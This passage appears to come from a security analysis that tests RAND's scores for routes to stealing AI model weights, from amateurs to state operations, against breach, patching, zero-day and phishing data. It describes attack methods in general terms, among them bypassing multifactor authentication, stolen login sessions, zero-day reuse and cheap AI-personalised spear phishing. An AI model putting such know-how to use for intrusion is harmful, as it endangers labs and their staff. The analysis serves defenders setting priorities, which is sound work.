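In all 38 rows, scores stay the same or rise from left to right, as expected when each tier includes the ones below it. Social engineering is the only route that has or ties for the highest score in every column, so deceiving a lab's staff is among the routes most likely to work for attackers at every tier.

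The next table shows how many of the 38 routes get each score in each tier. This tally does not come from RAND.

| Tier | Score 5 | Score 4 | Score 3 | Score 2 | Score 1 | Total above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 7 | 28 | 10 |
| OC2 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 23 | 15 |
| OC3 | 2 | 11 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 29 |
| OC4 | 9 | 9 | 11 | 8 | 1 | 37 |
| OC5 | 20 | 9 | 7 | 2 | 0 | 38 |

The last column matters because Nevo and colleagues counted a route as feasible for a tier if its score was above 1.

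### Amateurs and lone professionals

The highest-scoring routes for an amateur are flaws that already have a patch, social engineering, and exposed credentials (passwords or keys left where an outsider can find them). Each scores 3 and gives the amateur roughly even odds, mostly because someone at the company didn't install an update, believed a false message or left a password in a public file.

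Seven more routes get a 2. They are reported flaws without a full patch, password guessing, widening illegitimate access, misconfigured systems, extra copies of sensitive data, prompts that make an AI model run code, and planted devices such as USB sticks. The other 28 routes get a 1.

Scores change little from the previous tier to the lone professional, which fits the small increase in resources. Nine rows rise by one point each, and the other 29 stay the same. Social engineering and flaws that already have a patch now score highest, at 4. Five routes open, meaning they go from 1 to 2: individual zero-days, flaws in the ML stack, compromise of the ML supply chain, outside code, and the services and equipment that the lab uses. All five are mainly technical, and no new physical or human route opens, which makes sense for one person with several weeks and $10,000.

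### The jump at OC3

The step to OC3 is the biggest in the matrix. Scores rise in 28 rows, and 14 routes open. Social engineering and widening illegitimate access score highest, at 5. Another 11 routes score 4, including zero-days, bribery, extortion and all the main supply-chain routes except vendors.

Of the 15 routes already open to the lone professional, all rise except exploiting flaws that have a patch, which stays at 4. This is probably because most of the remaining uncertainty is about the target. If the company has installed its updates, a gang of ten can't exploit an old flaw any better than one person can.

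Bribery and extortion both go from 1 to 4 in this step, while no other row gains more than two points between neighbouring tiers. Money and manpower surely explain part of the jump. A lone professional with $10,000 for the whole operation can hardly tempt a well-paid engineer, but a syndicate with $1 million and ten people can make a serious offer and spend months finding someone who might take it.

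But OC3 also includes insiders, which could explain much of the jump in the bribery row. The row's full name is "Bribes and cooperation", and Nevo and colleagues include disgruntled employees seeking revenge among the people who might cooperate. Because the score describes the best attacker in the tier, the 4 could reflect such an employee even if no one paid a bribe.

Without such an employee, an outside gang could then score anywhere from 1 to 4. Its score shouldn't be lower than the lone professional's 1, because the gang has more of everything, and it can't be higher than the published 4. In principle, the insider could explain anywhere from none to all of the three-point jump.

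The extortion row is some evidence that insiders don't fully explain the jump in scores at OC3. An employee who already wants to steal the weights has little need to threaten anyone, so counting employees in OC3 should do little to raise the extortion score, yet it makes exactly the same jump. The experts apparently thought that criminals could put real pressure on staff. Nevo and colleagues note that even minor criminals can find out where a person lives and threaten them, so the 1 for amateurs looks a bit low. Perhaps the experts doubted that an amateur would be willing to go that far.

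However, both rows stay at 4 in the OC4 column, where the attacker has 100 people, a year and specialists in recruiting human sources. An intelligence service should be clearly better than a criminal gang at getting employees to cooperate. Either it is better and a 20-point band hides the difference, or the insider has already raised the OC3 score. The insider may even be keeping the OC4 score up, because OC4 includes all of OC3's capacities and so can't score lower.

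Scores for two physical routes follow a similar pattern, rising at OC3 and staying the same at OC4. Direct physical access to sensitive systems goes from 1 to 3, and planted devices go from 2 to 4. Insiders may well have raised these scores too, since an employee with a pass can walk past the guard. Candidate placement, where already having an employee inside is no obvious help, stays at 1 for OC3.

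A lab worried only about outside gangs should probably treat the 4 for bribery as an upper limit and the 4 for extortion as closer to a real estimate. For a lab worried about its own staff, the bribery scores matter less than the access an insider already has.

### What states add

At OC4, nine routes share the top score of 5:

- flaws for which a patch exists
- individual zero-days
- social engineering
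- exposed credentials
- widening illegitimate access
- extra copies of sensitive data
- compromise of the ML supply chain
- services and equipment the lab uses
- outside code built into the codebase

Most of these were already strong for a syndicate, so the top of the column shows fairly little about what is special about a state. The six rows that gain two points are more informative: zero-days at scale, eavesdropping and wiretaps, extra copies of sensitive data, evasion of physical access controls such as electronic locks and cameras, candidate placement, and organisational leverage (financial or legal pressure on the lab as a whole, for example through an investor).

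Most of them depend on things that money alone can't quickly buy. For example, a state can require researchers to report new software flaws to it, which gives it a steady supply of zero-days. Nevo and colleagues stress that defending against an attacker with 50 zero-days is a different problem from defending against an attacker with two, because the larger supply lets the attacker get through both the monitoring software and several layers of defence. A state can also train agents long before it has picked a target, then have them apply for jobs at whichever company it chooses.

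The extra copies stand out from the other entries because exploiting a forgotten backup doesn't especially call for a state's abilities. The most likely explanation is that a hundred people with a year have time to search for copies that the lab's own security team doesn't know about.

The final step, to OC5, barely raises the software scores, because most of them were already at 4 or 5. The rows that gain two points are access to air-gapped networks, evasion of physical access controls, armed break-in, candidate placement, organisational leverage and organisationally approved access, where the lab's leaders agree to let the attacker in. A top-priority operation can get into disconnected, locked or guarded places, and it can influence the institution as well as individual employees.

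Not all of the low OC5 scores reflect limits on what a major state can do. Military takeover gets a 2. Nevo and colleagues write that seizing a building is not too difficult for a state but would carry an enormous cost and probably provoke serious retaliation, so the low score mostly reflects willingness. Misconfigured systems get a 3 at OC5, the same as at OC3, because the score includes the chance that the weakness exists, and a larger budget doesn't help an attacker exploit a configuration error that nobody made. Deliberate backdoors in security products also get a 2, but for these capability does seem to be the main obstacle, because an attacker needs influence over the standard or the manufacturer.

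### Eight routes or nine

Nevo and colleagues write that eight routes are likely infeasible for OC1 to OC3, with a score of 1, but likely feasible for OC4 or OC5, with a score above 1. A recount of their table gives nine:

| Route | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion of physical access controls | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Candidate placement | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Organisational leverage | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 2 | 4 |
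| Model extraction | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Side-channel attacks | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Penetration of physical hardware security | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Deliberate backdoors in access control | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The count of eight probably leaves out military takeover, the only one of the nine that opens at OC5 rather than OC4. The study's summary puts the number of routes that are likely infeasible for nonstate attackers at about a dozen. That figure doesn't match the table under the same definition and may be left over from an earlier draft of the scores.

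The difference between eight and nine is a small error, and few labs will plan for an invasion anyway. The uncertainty of the scores in these rows matters more. Seven of the nine rows (four physical routes, two human intelligence routes and side-channel attacks) belong to categories on which the experts disagreed strongly. On model extraction, their views ranged from very easy to obviously infeasible. Only the backdoors row comes from a category where opinions were fairly close. The division between what states can do and what everyone else can do, one of the study's headline results, therefore depends mostly on scores that its own experts were unsure about.

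The experts agreed more about the lower three tiers, so the 1s to the left of that line are more reliable than the scores to the right. But "infeasible" is a strong word for a 1, which allows a success rate of one in five. "Feasible" is also generous, because five of the eight routes that first count as feasible at OC4 score only a 2 there, meaning that a standard state operation using them would fail more often than it succeeded.

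### Where the ranking runs out

The matrix gives 20 of the 38 routes a 5 for OC5, the most dangerous attacker. They include unpatched software, eavesdropping, bribery, candidate placement and four of the five zero-day and supply-chain routes in the first table. The scores therefore don't show which of these 20 a top-priority state operation is most likely to succeed with.

The amateur's column has the opposite problem, with 28 routes tied at the bottom. This matters less to a defender choosing what to fix first, who would leave those routes for later anyway.

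One way to compare the columns is by how often two routes have different scores. The last column of the table shows, for each tier, the share of the 703 possible pairs of routes whose scores differ and which can therefore be ranked.

| Tier | Routes tied for first place | Pairs with different scores |
|---|---|---|
| OC1 | 3 | 43% |
| OC2 | 2 | 57% |
| OC3 | 2 | 78% |
| OC4 | 9 | 78% |
| OC5 | 20 | 65% |

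On a five-point scale, the share of pairs with different scores could not be much higher than 78 percent. Spreading the 38 routes as evenly as possible over the five scores would raise it only to 82 percent. The ranking is therefore most detailed for OC3 and OC4, but the OC3 column mixes insiders with outside gangs, and the OC4 column contains many of the scores that the experts disputed.

Some routes are tied for every attacker. Individual zero-days, compromise of the ML supply chain, outside code, and services and equipment all score 1, 2, 4, 5 and 5. Bribery and extortion share another set of scores, as do candidate placement, organisational leverage and evasion of physical access controls. Of the 38 rows, 19 have the same scores as at least one other row. The matrix therefore can't help someone choose between checking outside code and checking equipment, whichever tier they have in mind,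 although the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues later consulted did rate software and hardware differently.

The bands are so wide that even different scores can mislead. Suppose three routes have true success rates of 41, 59 and 61 percent. The first two both score 3, although they are 18 points apart, and the third scores 4, although it is only two points above the second. Neighbouring scores can stand for almost the same chance or for chances nearly 40 points apart. A route with a 4 is also not necessarily twice as likely to work as a route with a 2, since the true ratio could be anywhere from one and a half to four.

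The bands are especially coarse at the two ends. A route that works 81 percent of the time and one that works 99 percent both get a 5, though the first fails about 19 times as often. At the bottom, an amateur gets a 1 for both finding a zero-day and carrying out a military takeover. An amateur might conceivably find a zero-day, perhaps one time in ten, but has essentially no chance of a military takeover.

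The scores are still useful. A gap of two points or more means a difference of over 20 percentage points if both scores are right, so a team facing OC4 attackers has good reason to worry about exposed credentials (5) before misconfigured systems (3). A one-point gap is much weaker evidence, and when scores tie, the team has to consider other factors, such as how often attackers use each route in practice and how much blocking it would cost.

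### The asterisks

Nevo and colleagues put an asterisk on seven rows to mark attacks whose nature could change very rapidly. These are social engineering, password guessing and all five AI-specific routes: flaws in the ML stack, compromise of the ML supply chain, prompts that make a model run code, model extraction and model distillation (training a copy on the original model's answers).

A score with an asterisk could rise or fall. The study suggests that scores for social engineering will rise, because deceptive messages tailored to one person would probably be among the first attacks to benefit from AI tools. The AI-specific routes have asterisks more because the field is young. Attackers may find new methods, but labs may also fix the careless engineering that makes some of these attacks easy today.

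The authors expected the marked rows to age badly, and these include social engineering, which leads or ties for the lead in every tier. Anyone using the matrix in late 2026 is relying on judgements that are more than two years old.

The rows without an asterisk may also be out of date. None of the four rows on running unauthorised code has one, including the two on zero-days, although software that helps people find flaws would affect them directly. Compromise of the ML supply chain has an asterisk, but compromise of ordinary outside code, which has the same scores, does not. The asterisks mark what seemed likely to change as of 2024, so a team updating the matrix shouldn't limit its checks to those seven rows.

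## Testing the scores for software flaws: unpatched systems and zero-days

Security companies publish yearly figures on how attackers get in and how quickly victims install patches, so the rows on software flaws are easier to check than most of the matrix. For both amateurs and lone professionals, RAND scores flaws that already have a patch two points higher than individual zero-days. If that gap is real, a lab worried about these attackers should install updates before spending anything on exotic threats.

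### From discovery to patch

Most flaws begin as a programmer's mistake that nobody has noticed. Eventually somebody finds the mistake and can report it to the vendor, sell it or keep it for private use. The flaw is a zero-day until the vendor and the wider security community learn about it. The vendor then needs time to write a patch, and every customer needs more time to install it.

| Stage | Who knows about the flaw | What a lab can do | RAND's scores, OC1 to OC5 |
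|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | The finder and anyone the finder tells | Rely on other layers of defence | 1, 2, 4, 5, 5 |
| Reported, but without a full patch | The vendor and often the public | Isolate the software or switch it off | 2, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Patch available but not installed | Anyone who looks | Install the patch | 3, 4, 4, 5, 5 |

Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL, went from the first stage to the last. RAND notes that attackers reportedly exploited it for months before it was disclosed in 2014, and that many systems remained vulnerable long after a patch came out.

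The last stage suits almost anyone, because toolkits such as Metasploit let people with very little expertise check a system for many kinds of known flaws. The middle stage suits attackers who can move quickly. Zero-days suit attackers with the skill to find one or the money to buy one.

For syndicates and standard state operations, the zero-day row scores a point higher than the row for reported flaws without a full patch, although one might expect an attack to get easier at each stage. This is probably because an attacker who hunts for zero-days can pick software that the lab uses, whereas an attacker who relies on reported flaws has to hope that one without a full patch turns up in that software during the operation. Some of these flaws do last a while. Microsoft, for example, took months to fully patch ProxyNotShell, even though attackers were exploiting it on a large scale.

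### Breaches that begin with a flaw

Verizon, an American telecoms company, publishes a yearly Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) based on data from many contributors. The 2026 edition covers November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026). Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR* reports that 31 percent of the breaches started with an attacker exploiting a software flaw, up from 20 percent a year earlier. Stolen credentials had been the most common starting point in all the earlier editions. Insurance Journal's *Verizon DBIR Says Software Vulnerabilities Aren’t Being Patched Quick Enough* (2026) puts their share at 13 percent in the 2026 edition.

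Mandiant, a Google company that investigates break-ins, found nearly the same share in its 2025 cases. Google's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) reports that exploits accounted for 32 percent of intrusions, ranking first for the sixth year running. Voice phishing, in which the attacker phones the victim, came second at 11 percent. These shares cover only cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker got in, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

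A list of breaches leaves out failed attempts, so it can't give a success rate. The 31 percent figure therefore doesn't support a feasibility score of 2, even though it falls between 20 and 40 percent. Suppose 31 of 100 breaches began with a software flaw. The attackers' success rate would be 78 percent if they had tried such flaws 40 times, but 0.3 percent if they had tried 10,000 times.

The two reports also cover detected attacks on all kinds of organisations, and neither counts attempts on AI labs. They combine old flaws with zero-days, so their headline shares can't test the two rows separately. The reports are good evidence that attackers in general still gain a lot from exploiting software flaws.

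### How fast companies patch

Figures on patching are a better test of the low tiers, because an attack on an old flaw depends mostly on whether the target still has it. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. Organisations in the Verizon data patched only 26 percent of these flaws in 2025, down from 38 percent in 2024, according to SecurityWeek. The median time for full patching rose from 32 days to 43, presumably counting only the flaws that organisations fixed.

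Volume is part of the problem, as the median organisation had 50 percent more flaws from the catalogue to patch than a year earlier. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* reports that Verizon's researchers blame the rise in exploitation more on slow patching than on attackers' use of AI.

Even a diligent company can struggle to patch every flaw. Suppose that 20 flaws from the catalogue affect its systems, and that on any given day it has a 95 percent chance of having patched each one. If those chances are independent, it has patched all 20 on only 36 percent of days. On the other 64 percent, at least one flaw remains unpatched, although exploiting it may not get an attacker close to the weights.

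Attackers often exploit flaws before a patch is released. Google's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* (2026) estimates that the mean time to exploit a flaw is minus seven days, or a week before the patch. Prompt patching could still prevent most attacks, because a few extreme cases can produce such a mean. If attackers exploit nine flaws three days after the patch and a tenth flaw 97 days before it, the mean is minus seven days. A company that patched everything within two days would have avoided nine of the ten attacks.

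The mean also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which are probably the large majority. RAND cites almost 30,000 critical flaws reported over a decade, or about 3,000 a year. AttackerKB, a crowdsourced database, listed at least 186 exploited flaws of any severity that were discovered in 2022. A lab that knows which flaws are under attack can therefore fix a fairly short list first.

In the low tiers, an OC1 operation lasts several days and an OC2 operation several weeks, so either can easily fit into a 43-day patching delay. The amateur (OC1) mostly has to wait until someone else has built a usable tool for the flaw, while the professional (OC2) can adapt a rougher one. That seems a reasonable basis for the one-point difference between their scores.

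Verizon's figures fit scores of 3 and 4 for an average company, the kind of target RAND asked about. The fall in the patching rate since 2024 is a reason to raise both estimates a little, though probably not by a whole 20-point band. Both scores would be too high for a lab that installs urgent patches within two days, which is a much harder target.

### What one zero-day costs

According to RAND, zero-days sell for between $10,000 and $2.5 million, depending on the platform. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues repeated this range in 2026, but its upper end may be out of date. *What Is a Bug Worth?* describes a 2024 programme in which the broker Crowdfense offered $9 million for zero-click attacks, which work without the victim doing anything.

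The table compares the most that a single operation in each tier can spend with these prices and with RAND's example of $500,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run code through the Chrome browser.

| Price of one zero-day | OC2 ($10,000) | OC3 ($1 million) | OC4 ($10 million) | OC5 ($1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | The whole budget | 1% | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| $500,000 | 50 times the budget | 50% | 5% | 0.05% |
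| $2.5 million | 250 times the budget | 2.5 times the budget | 25% | 0.25% |
| $9 million | 900 times the budget | 9 times the budget | 90% | 0.9% |

A lone professional could buy only the cheapest zero-day, and doing so would use up the whole budget. A flaw at that price probably affects software that few people use, so it would help only if the lab used that software. The professional's score of 2 must therefore be based mainly on finding a flaw rather than buying one.

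RAND distinguishes flaws in software that nearly everyone runs from flaws that matter to one particular target. The first kind is much harder to find and more valuable. Penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems, regularly find the second kind. Someone with several weeks and the right skills might find one in an obscure tool on a lab's network. A 20 to 40 percent chance seems fair, though perhaps slightly generous, because the flaw also has to lead towards the weights.

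A syndicate could buy the Chrome flaw with half its budget, but one flaw may not be enough. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's review of the zero-days of 2025, describes several attacks that needed three or more flaws in sequence. Three flaws at $500,000 each would cost $1.5 million, which is more than the syndicate has. The OC3 score of 4 is therefore hard to justify by purchases alone, and makes more sense for a group that finds its own flaws or already has some.

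An exploit that Google obtained in late 2025 shows how the rows depend on each other. It targeted a SonicWall remote-access device by combining two flaws that already had patches with one zero-day. An attacker could use the zero-day only after getting onto the device, and Google saw it used only together with the older flaws. Installing the patches would have stopped the attack in that form. But SonicWall had released one of the patches in March 2024 without listing the flaw in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities, so its customers had little reason to install it quickly.

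Published prices are also only a rough guide to what an attacker would pay. Crowdfense is a broker, so its offer is what it would pay the person who found the flaw, and the final buyer probably pays more. Some brokers may refuse to sell to criminals at any price.

### Why a state pays less than the price

RAND warns that such prices overstate what an attack costs a state that reuses its tools. The better measure is the marginal cost, the cost of one more attack.

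Suppose a state spends $500,000 on a zero-day and uses it in 20 operations. The average cost is $25,000 per operation, and a twenty-first would require almost no new spending. But each use gives a defender a chance to notice the flaw and report it. If that happens once in every 20 uses, the expected replacement cost is $25,000 per use, or 0.25% of an OC4 budget.

The calculation holds when a state uses a good flaw against an important target. If only a few flaws can do a particular job, the state may be unwilling to risk one on a less important operation, even though it can easily afford a replacement. Whether it would risk one against a lab depends largely on how badly it wants the weights.

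Criminals can also reuse zero-days. In 2025 a group claiming a connection to the extortion brand CL0P exploited flaws in Oracle's business software weeks before a patch was available, then sent threatening emails to executives at many organisations. Each additional victim lowered the cost per attack. Charrier and colleagues found that FIN11, the brand's main user, or groups associated with FIN11 had used zero-days in four of the previous five years. Such a group might already have a suitable flaw when it targets a lab, in which case the price comparison makes OC3 look weaker than it is.

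Reuse only works while the flaw stays secret. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined how long that lasts. According to The Intercept (2017), its data came from a company that sells zero-days to governments. Defense Daily's *RAND Study Finds Zero-Day Software Vulnerabilities Have A Lifespan of Almost Seven Years* reports that the dataset held more than 200 flaws, which took an average of 6.9 years to go from private discovery to public disclosure. The 2024 study of model weights cites a median of five years from the same work. The two figures are consistent, because if flaws face the same risk of exposure every year and last 6.9 years on average, half will be exposed within 4.8 years. At that rate, about seven in eight would stay secret through a year-long OC4 operation.

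These numbers are historical, and they come from a single seller that had a strong incentive to prefer long-lasting flaws. Vendors may well find flaws faster now, but the average life would have to fall to a small fraction of 6.9 years before a typical zero-day became useless within one operation.

### Who used zero-days in 2025

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days that attackers exploited in 2025, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They define a zero-day as a flaw that attackers exploited before a patch was publicly available. RAND uses a narrower definition, in which the vendor doesn't know about the flaw, so some of the 90 may belong in the row for reported flaws without a full patch.

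The count includes only attacks that someone detected and disclosed, so the true number is probably higher. Investigators also often can't tell who was responsible. SecurityWeek's *Google: Half of 2025’s 90 Exploited Zero-Days Aimed at Enterprises* reports a known attacker for fewer than half of the 90.

Google linked nine zero-days to criminals who were after money, compared with five in 2024 and ten in 2023. Two of the nine reportedly led to ransomware. This shows that criminals can use zero-days, but nine in a year across all the world's criminal groups looks like weak support for a score of 4, which means a 60 to 80 percent chance for a single operation.

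The low number may partly reflect a lack of need, since most criminals have little reason to use a zero-day while companies leave so many old flaws unpatched. RAND asked how likely the most capable attacker in the tier would be to succeed if it had to use this route, and FIN11 clearly could do it. A 4 is defensible for the best syndicates, though a 2 or 3 seems closer for a typical ransomware crew.

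The evidence for states is stronger. Google linked at least ten zero-days to espionage groups connected to China, about twice as many as in 2024. State espionage groups concentrated on security products and edge devices, such as the routers and remote-access gateways between a company's network and the internet. Every lab has edge devices, and most such devices can't run the software that companies use to detect intruders. This evidence fits a score of 5 for OC4 well, although a count of successful attacks can't confirm a success rate above 80 percent.

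States can also buy zero-days they can't develop themselves. For the first time, Google linked more zero-days to commercial surveillance vendors, which sell spyware and the means to install it, than to states' own espionage groups. The vendors' products mostly target phones and browsers, so they are better suited to spying on a lab's staff than to breaking into its servers. Still, these vendors make it more plausible that many intelligence agencies, not only the best, can obtain a zero-day.

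### Holding fifty at once

RAND's 2024 report puts "direct access to zero-days at scale" in a separate row, with scores of 1, 1, 2, 4 and 5, because a large supply can defeat defences that would stop an attacker with only one or two. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' 2026 list has no such row, so RAND's approach seems better for model weights.

Buying 50 zero-days at $500,000 each would cost $25 million, two and a half times the budget of an OC4 operation. If each flaw lasts 6.9 years on average, a state could then maintain that stock by buying about seven new ones a year for roughly $3.6 million, about a thousandth of what the US Department of Defense budgeted for cyber operations in 2020. Heavy use would shorten the time each flaw lasts and raise the cost, but a major state could afford even ten times as much.

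States also have cheaper sources of zero-days. RAND cites a Chinese law that requires people to tell the government about zero-days before they tell the vendor, as well as reports that the government uses this information in attacks. Chinese groups also obtained flaws that the US National Security Agency had been keeping for itself, and used one of them at least four years before its discovery. In a 2025 campaign, attackers connected to China stole data, possibly including source code, from technology companies. Charrier and colleagues suggest that the attackers could use this data to find new flaws.

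None of this shows how many zero-days any state holds, because Google counts flaws that attackers have used, while a stock consists mainly of flaws that outsiders haven't seen. The best-documented operations used far fewer than 50. Stuxnet, the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme, used at least four, and so did a campaign that spied on employees of the security company Kaspersky through their iPhones. Given this evidence, the experts' strong disagreement about this row is understandable. The arithmetic and the Chinese law make a 4 for OC4 plausible for the largest states, but less so for the many smaller intelligence agencies in the same tier. The syndicates' 2 looks generous, since nothing public suggests that a criminal group has ever held dozens.

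### Whether the gap still holds

For amateurs, the gap between old flaws and zero-days looks as wide as it did in 2024. Even the cheapest zero-day costs ten times an amateur's budget, and several days is very little time for someone with limited expertise to find one. Organisations have also become worse at installing patches.

It probably holds for lone professionals too, but there is less evidence. Their score of 4 for old flaws fits the patching data. Their score of 2 for zero-days depends on how much skill and time it takes to find a flaw, which could change quickly. The Atlantic Council describes a Google report of hackers using AI to find and exploit a zero-day, apparently for the first time. Zero-days also sometimes spread to other attackers before a patch exists. In July 2025 a Russian criminal group used one to distribute malware, and Google found signs that other attackers were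 exploiting the same flaw around the same time.

The gap also depends on how quickly the target patches. A lab that patches within a day or two could lower the professional's chance of success with old flaws to the level of a 2, the same as for zero-days. Patching even faster would then do little against this attacker, and the lab would gain more by limiting what an intruder can reach.

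## Testing the scores for social engineering and stolen credentials

RAND gives an amateur a 3, or roughly even odds, for both social engineering and exploiting exposed credentials. These scores are easier to test than the scores for software flaws in that researchers can count failed attempts as well as successful ones, because many companies send their own employees fake phishing emails and record who clicks.

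### How deception becomes access

In ordinary phishing, an attacker sends many people the same message, which seems to come from a colleague, a supplier or the IT department. Some recipients open a malicious file or type their password into a fake login page. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one person or a small group.

The average company in RAND's scores also uses multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. Attackers can get around the basic versions by using a fake login page to collect the code, or by phoning the help desk, pretending to be an employee who has lost a phone, and asking for a reset. They can also steal a login session, the data a website uses to recognize a user who has already signed in, and get in without a password or code. An attacker who uses exposed credentials doesn't have to deceive anyone.

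Social engineering and credential theft take patience and some nerve but little technical skill, because an employee supplies the access and the attacker doesn't have to break in. Beginners can also rent the technical tools. RAND cites a phishing service that defeats multifactor authentication and costs $400 a month, well within an amateur's $1,000 budget.

The breach of the games company Electronic Arts in 2021 was cheaper still. By the hackers' account, which Vice reported that year, they paid $10 for a stolen login session and used it to enter the company's internal chat. There they told IT support that they had lost a phone at a party, and support gave them a new login code. They then stole the source code of several products. The hackers may have been more experienced than an OC1 attacker, but an amateur could have afforded every step.

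### What employees do with fake phishing

*Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that UC San Diego Health, a hospital group, ran on 19,789 employees in 2023. Each employee received one simulated phishing email a month for eight months. The share who clicked depended heavily on the message, at 1.8 percent for a notice about an Outlook password and 30.8 percent for a supposed change to the vacation policy. In the first month 9.7 percent of employees clicked, and by the end 56 percent had clicked at least once.

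Two other large datasets fall within the same range:

| Study | Who received the emails | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 19,789 hospital employees, eight emails each | 1.8% to 30.8% clicked, depending on the message |
| Rozema and Davis (2025), *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work* | 12,511 employees of a US financial technology firm, one email each | 7.0% clicked on easy-to-spot messages, 15.0% on hard ones |
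| Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), *Breaking Bad Email Habits* | 19,341 university employees, 17 campaigns from 2016 to 2020 | 12.5% clicked; 3.0% entered credentials in campaigns that tracked this |

Click rates overstate the attacker's success, because a click achieves little unless the attacker can also exploit a browser flaw. The share of people who enter credentials is a better guide. In the university data, roughly one click in four led to someone entering a password, if the campaigns that tracked passwords were typical. An attacker with a password still has to get past the second factor.

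These click rates apply only to messages that arrive, and real attackers also have to get past mail filters. UC San Diego Health had set its filter to let the tests through, but during two months the setting was wrong for one group of employees, and the filter quarantined nearly all of that group's fake emails. A commercial test is probably easier for a filter to detect than a fresh attack.

### Whether training lowers the odds

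Training hardly changes these numbers. In the hospital trial, employees who clicked saw a page of advice or an interactive exercise, while those in a control group saw an error message. Across the ten messages, the trained groups' click rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the control group's. Ho and colleagues found that more than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which probably explains much of why the training had so little effect.

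*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2021), an earlier experiment, followed more than 14,000 employees of one company for 15 months and found that training after a click did not make people more resistant and could even make them more susceptible. Rozema and Davis also found no significant effect, but their study is weaker evidence than its size suggests because only 462 people went untrained. At a click rate of about 10 percent, that gives a margin of error of nearly three percentage points either way, so the study could easily have missed an effect as small as the one at the hospital.

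Employees are more useful for reporting phishing. Lain and colleagues found that reports from staff let a large company detect new phishing campaigns quickly. Rozema and Davis compared the times of reports and clicks for each combination of message and training group, and in 36 to 55 percent of cases somebody reported the message before anyone clicked. An early report gives the security team a chance to remove the message from other inboxes.

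### Messages written by people and by AI

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Heiding, Lermen and colleagues divided 101 volunteers into four groups and compared how often they clicked on different phishing emails. The click rate was 12 percent for an ordinary phishing email, 54 percent for an email written by human experts, 54 percent for emails that an AI tool researched and wrote by itself, and 56 percent for emails that the tool produced with human help. The journal version, *Evaluating Large Language Models’ Ability to Automate Spear Phishing* (2026), gives the same figures.

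The equal scores for people and AI are less impressive than they look. Each group had about 25 people, so the margin of error on 54 percent is about 20 points either way. The human experts wrote one email for their whole group, while the tool wrote a separate one for each person. The volunteers had signed up to receive targeted marketing emails, so they had some reason to trust an unexpected message about their interests.

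*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger field trial, run on 7,741 people at a university as part of its awareness training. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9 percent of recipients, compared with 10.0 percent for emails personalised by AI and 24.2 percent for emails personalised by people. The AI system started with only an email address, read the first five search results for it, and used only open models on the researchers' own computers. A more determined attacker with better models would probably get clicks from more than 10 percent of recipients.

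Price matters as much as the click rate here. Personalising an email with AI cost about three cents, and Czybik and colleagues spent only $150 to write to all 3,310 people they found public information about. A person can still write a better message than AI can, but can't research thousands of people in a few days. An amateur could therefore afford to send tailored messages to a lab's entire staff.

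*Context-Aware Spear Phishing*, a 2026 study of readers' ratings, supports the same conclusion. Participants found AI-written emails based on people's social media posts less suspicious than real phishing emails from the collection of the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body. The more personal an AI-written email seemed, the less suspicious they found it. But judging emails for a study differs from reading them during a workday, so the field trial is the better guide to what employees would do.

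### A hundred messages at two percent

RAND scores the chance that one operation succeeds, and one operation can include many messages. Suppose each message has a 2 percent chance of giving the attacker a working login, which is a little below the share of university employees who entered credentials. If the attacker writes to 100 people and their responses are independent, the chance that none of them gives up a login is 0.98^100, or about 13 percent, so the attacker has about an 87 percent chance of getting at least one account.

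| Chance per message | 10 recipients | 100 recipients | 1,000 recipients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% | 99% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% | Over 99.9% |

Training that lowers the click rate by a point or two therefore does little against a large campaign. Cutting the chance that each message works from 2 percent to 0.5 percent helps substantially when the attacker writes to 100 people, but hardly at all when the attacker writes to 1,000.

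Some people are easier to deceive than others, which the calculation ignores. Hydari and colleagues found that employees who clicked on one test clicked on the next 20.0 percent of the time, compared with 9.3 percent for those who hadn't. Such differences help the attacker slightly. If ten of the 100 recipients have an 11 percent chance each and the other 90 have a 1 percent chance, the average is still 2 percent, but the chance of at least one success rises from 86.7 to 87.4 percent.

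The assumption that each message succeeds or fails independently is more doubtful, since one filter or one early report can stop a whole campaign. Suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a filter blocks every message, and that otherwise 4 percent of recipients give up a login. The average success rate is still 2 percent per message, but the attacker's chance of getting at least one account falls to 49 percent. A lab gains much more from defences that stop the whole campaign than from making each employee a little more careful.

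### When an account counts

Gaining access to an account counts as a success in RAND's sense only if it brings the attacker closer to the weights. A recruiter's login that shows only job applications probably wouldn't count, but a researcher's login might.

If only one account in ten is useful in this sense, the 2 percent chance per message becomes 0.2 percent, and the chance of getting a useful account from 100 messages drops from 87 to 18 percent, which is a score of 1. The amateur's score of 3 is right only if between about a quarter and just under half of the accounts are useful. That share seems plausible for the average tech company that RAND asked about, where an ordinary account often opens shared documents and internal chat that help an intruder plan the next step. But it seems too high for a lab that denies most of its staff access to the systems around the weights.

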